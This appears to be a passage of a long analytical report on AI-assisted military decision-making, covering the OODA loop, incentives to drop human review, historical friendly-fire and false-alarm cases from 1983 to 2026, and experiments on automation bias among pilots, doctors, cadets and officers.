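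In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from the earlier rounds. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) reports one captain saying that his team could now finish five or six tasks in the time one used to take. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends again showed much faster decisions, though analysts were still working through the data. Henley's official account of a later round, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or validity. In it, Ohlund says that the programme is moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems need judgement most, and we can infer little about them from the 97 per cent figure.

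### A fast loop and a good picture

Boyd did not think the faster loop was always better. He put most weight on the *orient* step, in which people form a picture of the world from their inheritance, culture, experience and present circumstances. Orientation, he wrote, "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act." A staff that expects launchers is more likely to mistake a rack of pipes for one. In Boyd's fuller version of the loop, the results of each action feed back into the picture, so a side gains by correcting its mistakes sooner than the enemy does. He also wanted higher headquarters to work at a slower rhythm than the units below them, so that the whole force stayed coherent.

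In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, the political scientist James Johnson (2022) doubts that machine learning can supply the orientation step of the loop. He argues that prediction from past cases works well in stable tasks such as logistics, but in war the enemy reacts and tries to change the rules, and some events, such as a nuclear crisis, have few precedents. People can reason from a few odd facts to the explanation that fits them best, and can notice when they are working on the wrong problem. Johnson concedes that human intuition also produces biases and blind spots, but he thinks people have a better chance than machines of coping with surprise.

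He wrote this before language models became part of Maven, and he overstates his case. In the third DASH round, the problems were new to both the software and the staff, and the best software handled them better. But people had written the briefing, and it contained no deliberate falsehoods. In a real war, the staff first have to work out what is happening while an enemy tries to mislead them.

The Soviet Union had this difficulty in the 1980s because of its own agents. Its VRYAN system used data on matters such as American blood banks and the movements of political leaders to estimate the likelihood of a surprise attack. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that KGB agents sent bogus reports because they were judged by how much information they brought in. A faster computer would have processed these reports sooner without correcting the errors in them.

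A rough rule shows when speed pays. It is worth waiting for another look if

p × r × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the picture is wrong, *r* is the share of such mistakes that the look would catch, *L* is the cost of acting on a mistake and *c* is the cost of the delay. Take the truck by the barn, and accept the software's 91 per cent at face value, so that *p* is 0.09. Suppose that a second look catches half of all mistakes and that a wrong strike costs 100, in invented units. The look is then worth 4.5. If the delay costs 3, the officer should wait. If the launcher may be about to fire again and the delay costs 20, the officer should not. For the ship, delay may cost the ship itself, so a second look is almost never worth it. Software can also make the second look quicker. That lowers *c*, so a faster force may have reason to check more.

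A faster decision loop in each battle does not settle the war either. Critics Johnson cites say that Boyd's model suits air combat but offers little to a government facing an insurgency, a civil war or a nuclear stand-off. Others complain that nobody can test it. If the winner must by definition have been inside the loser's loop, no battle can count against the theory. Scharre's example also poses a problem for the theory. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, with all the advantages in tempo that he describes, but were still fighting in Iraq years later.

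### When both rivals drop review

Military leaders may doubt the value of speed and still feel they have no choice but to pursue it. Robert Work, who approved Project Maven, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made bad decisions, but faster. The table below illustrates his worry with two rivals, A and B, who each choose whether to keep human review of their attacks. The payoffs are invented. A's comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

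| Invented payoffs (A, B) | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops review** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps review, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it, because A can then strike first. If B drops review, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by dropping it. A does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same holds for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both drop review and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept it.

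The result depends on the payoff of 4 for dropping review alone. A force that drops review gains speed, but it also makes mistakes that reviewers would have caught. It may shoot down its own aircraft, waste missiles on decoys or start a fight that neither government wanted. Suppose these mistakes cut the payoff from 4 to 2. Neither side would then gain by dropping review while the other kept it, so keeping it would be stable. But a false rumour that one side had dropped review might be enough to make the other follow, because it would expect a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If a side that kept review alone also got 2 instead of 0, because careful targeting made up for lost time, it would do best to keep review whatever its rival did.

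In his question, Work assumes that bad decisions win if they are made quickly. If they are bad enough, they lose, and the right response to an opponent who makes them is to keep reviewing one's own decisions.

Rivals also face each other more than once. With the original payoffs, each side might keep review until it discovers that the other has dropped it, then drop it for good. If discovery takes one round, neither side gains by dropping review first as long as the chance of another round is at least (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 1), or one in three. If discovery takes five rounds, the chance has to be at least about 80 per cent each time.

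Discovery would be slow because a government can count its rival's ships and aircraft but, as Scharre points out, can't easily measure the quality of its algorithms. Learning whether an officer on the other side reads the screen before approving an attack would be harder still. In the meantime, each side has to guess, and either could take the other's preparations as proof that the race had begun. Kania found that the PLA followed American programmes closely for fear of falling a generation behind, while Allen and Husain urged the United States on by pointing to its adversaries' investments.

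This dilemma mostly doesn't apply to ship defence. A ship with its guns on automatic threatens only what comes near it, so a rival has little reason to respond by automating its own attacks.

### Flash crashes and flash wars

Scharre also worries about what happens when both sides' machines react to each other, and compares it to the stock market. On 6 May 2010 an American firm's program was selling futures contracts at a rate tied to the volume of trading, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Share prices fell several per cent within minutes. The programs had followed their instructions, but nobody had planned their combined effect. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and prices soon recovered most of the loss.

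In a "flash war", weapons would set each other off in the same way. Imagine two fleets of drones on either side of a border, with every drone programmed to return fire at once and call in others nearby. One drone mistakes a flare for a missile and shoots. If each reply takes two seconds and involves twice as many drones as the last, more than a thousand are fighting after 20 seconds, when a supervisor may still be reading the first alert. The people who wrote each fleet's rules thought them reasonable, but could not test them against the other side's secret rules.

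Real weapons would probably escalate more slowly than this. Drones have to fly to their targets, launchers run out of missiles, and reinforcements may be hours away, while a computer can complete a trade in a fraction of a second. Traders across the market also respond to the same prices, but two armies' machines can affect each other only where they meet. The comparison therefore fits swarms already in contact, or cyber operations, better than a whole front. Scharre expects cyberwarfare to adopt AI fastest and thinks machine-speed combat along an entire front is several decades away.

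In other respects, comparing war to stock trading understates the danger. An exchange can stop every trader at once, and after the 2010 crash the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Scharre sees no good way to call a timeout in war, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Each side could build limits into its own machines, such as a cap on how many weapons may fire without a person's approval, but the side that stops first has to trust the other to stop as well. Falling prices also attract buyers, who push them back up, whereas losses in war often bring retaliation.

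Faster fighting might not make wars shorter. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Scharre says that people will probably still have to suffer and die before wars end, because the obstacle to ending them is political. A government has to decide that it has lost or that the terms on offer are good enough, and this may take months even if its drones are beaten quickly.

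## What happened when crews had minutes or seconds to judge a machine's warning?

A crew that sees a possible missile has minutes at most to respond. In 1983, 1988 and 2003, people in this position had to interpret a machine's output, and enough is known about each case to compare what the machine showed with what they believed and did.

### A Soviet satellite warning, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. A screen showed a missile launch from a base in the United States. Within minutes the count rose to five, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether it was real. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would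 need much of that time to fire back before it landed.

Petrov reported a false alarm and, in interviews years later, gave several reasons. He expected an American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Staff who watched the satellites' pictures could see no launch. Soviet ground radar might have shown whether the warning was real, but it could not detect a missile until it came over the horizon, so Petrov reported before he could be sure and then waited. No missiles came. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had looked like rocket exhaust to the satellite's sensors.

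Petrov's reasoning could have been wrong. A government that wanted to kill the Soviet leaders before they could respond might have started with a handful of missiles, or a faulty computer might have missed the rest of a larger attack. Petrov sometimes put the odds that the warning was real at even. If he thought so that night, his choice depended more on which mistake he considered worse than on which he considered likelier. He said he had not wanted to be the one who started a third world war.

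Most of the story comes from Petrov himself, and it became public only in the 1990s. No official Soviet report is available, and some details vary between interviews. Petrov judged the alarm correctly, but it is unclear whether a different report would have led to war. He controlled no weapons, other officers stood between him and the political leadership, and some specialists doubt that Soviet leaders would have fired without confirmation from radar.

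### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off on a routine flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The *Vincennes* shot it down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988), compares the crew's memories with the tapes from the ship's Aegis system. The table gives times in GMT and distances from the ship in nautical miles.

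| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track at 47 miles, transponder code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | An operator reads a military code and announces a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain tells headquarters he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
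| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire, and the crew repeats its radio warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |

The misidentification of the Airbus as an F-14 began with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft's transponder answers a coded radio challenge. The Airbus answered only in a mode that civilian aircraft use. But the operator had a separate device that picked up replies from a chosen patch of sky and did not follow the aircraft as it moved. He left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds and attributed a reply it picked up to the Airbus. Fogarty thought the reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground there, helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually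 far.

The second error is harder to explain. Aegis recorded a steady climb, but when the aircraft was about 15 miles away or less, the petty officer who relayed tactical information began to report a descent, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a story unconsciously makes the evidence fit it. Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer read out the range, which was falling, and others mistook it for the altitude. The captain's chief adviser on air defence could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but passed the report on instead. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. Another crew member remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

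Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output, but the inquiry contradicts this. Aegis measured the aircraft's height, speed and course and recorded its code, but it could not distinguish an Airbus from a fighter, and its radar operators could not even judge a contact's size. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. A crew member had put the label "F-14" on the large screen. Aegis gave no identification for the crew to reject. They believed what their colleagues said and did not check it against Aegis's data.

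Senior officers disagreed about whether the right altitude could have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Captain Will Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision, because the aircraft was still coming towards the ship from a military airfield and had not answered any warnings. Rogers made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

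The American military conducted the inquiry itself, without access to the flight recorders or other evidence from Iran. After the engagement, Crowe repeated the crew's errors, at first telling the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts. In 1992, after retiring, he acknowledged that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters, although its radio warnings had placed it in international waters.

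### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The crew challenged the object by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The object was a British Tornado jet starting its descent towards its base, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator.

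The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, but that waiting would probably have helped because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, but the cockpit gave no indication of it. The navigator had checked the switches and had no reason to think the IFF wasn't working.

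On 2 April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, named in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had identified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board's full report is classified, so less is publicly known about this case than about the Tornado. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer saw a false missile track and ordered the launchers made ready. The officer hadn't ordered anyone to fire, but the battery was in auto-fire mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

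Patriot crews killed three allied airmen, but distrusting the system would also have been dangerous. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriots were defending. The batteries engaged all nine and certainly or probably stopped each one, and none caused damage or deaths.

### The *Gettysburg* and the war with Iran

Forces have made similar errors in the war with Iran, but the public evidence is still too thin to reconstruct them. On 1 March 2026, US time, three American F-15s went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected a Kuwaiti fighter instead of a ground battery. On 4 December an American pilot ejected from an F-16 over the Strait of Hormuz. The military's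 preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026). All seven airmen survived these incidents.

The best-documented recent case is from December 2024, when the cruiser *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, was defending the carrier *Harry S. Truman* against drones and missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that Iran backs. The cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for cruise missiles and fired at both. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch for the carrier group didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws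 on the Navy's 152-page inquiry.

People on the *Vincennes* misreported the system's sound altitude data, whereas on the *Gettysburg* the equipment that should have marked the jets as friendly was failing. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in IFF and in Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had problems of its own. A new shift had just taken over without learning that IFF was down, so it saw the jets as unknown contacts, although The Washington Times (2025) says other data should still have shown they were friendly. The Navy later found that the IFF fault affected other ships as well, and has spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis.

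### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the machine showed | Was it right? | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missile launches | No | Doubted it | No deaths |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | A climbing aircraft, and one stray military code | Yes on altitude; the code came from elsewhere | Believed the code and misreported the altitude | 290 dead |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | No | Trusted it | 2 dead |
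| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | No | Left it in auto-fire, by Scharre's account | 1 dead |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Unknown contacts | Incomplete | Took them for cruise missiles | Jet lost, crew survived |

Neither always trusting the machine nor always trusting the person would have given the right result in all of these cases. Trusting the machine might have saved the people on the airliner, but it would not have saved the three airmen whom Patriots killed, and Petrov would have reported an attack. Trusting the person would have worked in Petrov's case, but the *Vincennes* crew misjudged the airliner, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little basis for doubting what the screen showed.

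Crews in these cases would have done better to check what the machine had measured and question the labels it had applied. The altitude on the *Vincennes* was a measurement, and it was correct. "Launch" and "anti-radiation missile" were labels that computers produced by applying rules to measurements, and the rules didn't suit the clouds over America or conditions over Kuwait. Separating measurements from labels is not a complete remedy, because the military code that misled the *Vincennes* crew was probably also a real signal, but from a different aircraft.

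### What the crews expected

Petrov's expectations helped him, because five missiles did not fit his idea of a nuclear attack. The *Vincennes* crew also had a clear idea of what to expect. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Commanders then told captains that they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. In the days before the shootdown, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July holiday. An aircraft that left Bandar Abbas during a gun battle and flew straight towards the ship fitted the crew's expectations, but it also fitted a scheduled flight that was 27 minutes late.

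The *Gettysburg* crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. In each case, people had little choice but to use what they knew to fill gaps in what the machine showed. Petrov had grounds to doubt his machine and had not spent the past hour in a gun battle, but he was not obviously more rigorous than the others.

### Settings and training

The criteria that the Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles were set long before the Tornado took off, without knowledge of how crowded the sky over Kuwait would be. They covered the many types in use around the world. The Ministry of Defence inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons that Iraq was known to have.

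The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board thought that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine missiles. To illustrate, suppose the computer mistakes one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile (an invented rate) and never misses a real one. It would then raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so 82 per cent of its alarms would be false. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same computer would have raised 941 alarms, about 4 per cent of them false. A crew would be wise to trust the alarms in that heavier attack, but to double-check them in the war that took place.

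None of the crews had enough practice at avoiding the mistake they made. The Patriot crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. The *Vincennes* had left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two of the usual exercises. Fogarty recommended that the Navy fly some of its practice drones like airliners, with civilian codes, close to simulated attackers. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was protecting. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites the cruiser's lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

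### Displays and missing links

The large screens in front of Captain Rogers could not show altitude as it changed. Officers had to look down at a smaller display to see it, and Rogers said he usually left that to operators with more practice reading it. After visiting a mock-up of the control room, Crowe recommended that the main screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The screens also showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the line, even though it was well inside the corridor.

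Useful information was often close by. Two men on the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, thought the aircraft was an airliner on a route that sailors associated with pilgrims to Mecca. Their captain judged that it was no threat, but none of this reached Rogers. The radio warnings didn't help much. Half went out on a military frequency, none made clear to a pilot which aircraft the ship meant, and the Airbus's crew, busy with the climb, were probably not listening to the civilian distress channel.

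The Patriot crew had even less information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at another battery. They also lacked the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, which would have given them another way to recognise the Tornado. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It asked for better links between air-defence systems and more control for operators. Those remedies depend on each other, because operators with more control but no new information would still be guessing.

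Petrov lost little by waiting for radar, since his job was to report attacks, not to fire on attackers. The other crews believed they might die if they waited. Waiting a few more seconds would probably have saved the Tornado, but the crew that fired on it had no way to know that.

### Why the cases give no error rate

These cases can't show how often people get such decisions wrong, because they were not a representative sample. The *Vincennes* and the Patriots are famous because people died, and Petrov because he seemed to have saved everyone. Histories don't cover the times a crew looked twice at a strange track and let it go. In the month before the *Vincennes* fired, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft, including 125 Iranian military ones and two airliners, and shot down no airliner.

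The Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties work out to one for every 20,500, but that isn't the crews' error rate, because many of those flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. The number of false alarms that crews dismissed is not public, so nobody can say whether they were usually good at catching the computer's mistakes. The count should also include the opposite error, as on the *Stark*, whose crew never fired at the jet that attacked them.

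## How well do people judge a machine's advice?

Experimenters decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, so they can count how often people take bad advice and how often they refuse good advice. Nobody can do this for the crews who did not fire on a strange track. Most of the early experiments tested pilots and doctors.

### Pilots and doctors

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka and other psychologists studying automation noticed that people given a machine's cue searched less for other evidence. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, recounts this work and also describes clinicians who accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. As a result, some patients got drugs they didn't need.

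Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's wrong advice. In an experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 per cent to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 per cent to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

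Making the machine more accurate can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more errors of over-reliance with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to look hard at the next. The more accurate machine may still be safer. Suppose one machine makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 labels and its users catch 60, while a better one makes 20 and its users catch four. The first lets 40 mistakes through and the second only 16. But a person's approval adds much less when the machine is good, because human review removes far fewer mistakes.

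### Nine thousand people and a picture of an aircraft

Those studies were small, and few concerned war. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer and some features partly or wholly hidden. After each answer, an adviser usually offered an opinion, and participants could change their minds.

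Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people switched their answers. After advice from an AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers attribute this pattern to a beginner's overconfidence, arguing that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot have learned where it fails. Skill at the task also mattered, as participants who got every practice picture wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

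Switching isn't a mistake in itself, however. Whether it is wise depends on who is more likely to be right. If a participant is right with probability *q*, the adviser is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree the adviser is right with probability

a(1 − q) ÷ [a(1 − q) + q(1 − a)]

When a participant who is right 77 per cent of the time disagrees with an adviser who is right 91 per cent of the time, there is a 75 per cent chance that the adviser is right, so the participant should switch. If the adviser is right only half the time, the chance falls to 23 per cent, and the participant should not switch. In the experiment, the advice was randomly right or wrong, but participants could not have known that. A low rate of switching could therefore mean that people resisted bad advice or refused good advice.

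One result does suggest that knowledge improved people's choices. Among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 as their AI background increased. But the sample included few real experts, since only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly. Participants also averaged just 2.65 out of five in practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

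### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The experiment had nine conditions. In eight of them, the adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, either extensively tested and trained or still being tested, and either right or wrong. In the ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

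| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Automation bias, as a share of easier rounds with an AI adviser | 3.9% | 9.0% |
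| Algorithm aversion, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets hardly distinguished between a human and an AI adviser, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction in either case. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. It was sensible to care about testing, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a claim about the adviser rather than to its performance. An officer with the same habit would do well only if suppliers described their products honestly.

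The paper reports two different sets of overall switching rates without explaining the difference. Its text gives 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, in line with the table above, while its summary statistics give 14 and 23 per cent. In both sets the cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as the public, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than any single rate.

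The figures for bias and aversion also need careful reading. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. A commander would want to know how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. In the paper's statistical model, that rate is 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

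The high rates of aversion seem to overstate how often people rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, but they counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who correctly said "friendly", heard the AI agree and kept the answer therefore seems to count as averse. The figures also support this reading. The AI was right in about half of these rounds, so aversion in 44.4 per cent of all rounds is aversion in nearly 90 per cent of the rounds with good advice. If cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, they already agreed with the AI in most of those. On that assumption, a rough estimate is that they accepted about half of the corrections they needed, rather than rejecting nine in ten.

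The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is the firmer result, though its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain it, but say they cannot prove this. Their model provides little support for this explanation, because after they controlled for whether someone was at West Point, a person's background in AI made no detectable difference to how often they followed wrong advice. Cadets may also have tried harder. They volunteered for the study in return for a small bonus in a compulsory course, and they were much better at recognising the aircraft.

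The finding is based entirely on 20 occasions when a cadet followed wrong advice. In the easier rounds, each participant saw only about one wrong AI answer on average, which is too few to show whether being misled changes anyone's trust. ChatGPT arrived during the three years between the surveys. The experiment also left out errors of omission, because all the advice arrived unprompted. Students looking at pictures also know that nobody will die as a result of their answers.

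Low-stakes studies may make people seem more gullible than they are at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks they knew nothing about. When specialists did a task from their own job, evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists are an exception, so a professional interest in the answer doesn't always prevent the bias.

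### Officers deciding on strikes

Studies of AI used closer to the decision to attack have mostly found that people are wary of it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, one of whom wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Each officer read nine versions of an imagined war in which the army used a new AI system, and rated how much they trusted it. Details such as the system's precision and the number of civilian deaths varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when people shared control with the AI and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. In the versions with the most civilian deaths, it averaged 0.47.

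These officers were rating a description, and some may have marked a system down because they disliked its results, even if they expected it to work as designed. An officer who reports distrusting AI in a questionnaire may still approve its nominations at the end of a long shift.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to measuring behaviour. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), its researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The difference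 disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the fear of automation bias until it sounds like an established fact, and he is right that much of the literature assumes the bias when it should test for it. He also warns against relying too much on one study. A comparison of approval rates shows which source people prefer, but people could trust the software less than a human analyst and still trust both too much.

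In 2024, Australian researchers showed 81 officer cadets video clips of about 20 seconds each (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon covering a patrol, and clicked to shoot if they saw hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and the researchers deliberately made some of the labels wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

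The researchers had told the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see the person for themselves, so they had good reason to rely on their eyes. But they often misjudged what they saw. In one set of clips, a stranger walked towards the patrol with either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, the usual kind for yes-or-no choices, cadets who saw the sharper footage decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when it was a camera. Correct labels might have prevented many of the mistaken shots at strangers with cameras if the cadets had used them. With 81 participants, the study could also have been too small to detect a moderate effect of the labels.

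### Under time pressure

Everyone in the aircraft test had a time limit, so it can't show how time pressure affects trust. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compared decisions the same people made with and without a time limit. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each session had a time limit.

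The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its bad advice. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the errors were larger.

To see why, it helps to measure how far someone moves towards advice. If *I* is the person's first estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight of the advice is

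w = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

An expert who first estimates 40 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the expert ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own, and for more when time was short. Experienced experts relied on it less.

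The same thing could happen when an officer uses software to estimate how many people are in a farmhouse. If the software estimates two and the officer first guessed eight, time pressure might move the officer's final estimate closer to two. The result is harder to apply to a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to strike, because the officer can't move part of the way towards the software's advice. It also comes from a small group doing one task, always with the AI session second. Earlier studies disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely on machines more or less.

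### What reduces misplaced trust

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but their record is mixed. They made Israeli personnel less averse to the software, but being more willing to approve its targets is an improvement only if the targets are good. A fluent explanation can also be wrong, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes raise people's trust in wrong recommendations.

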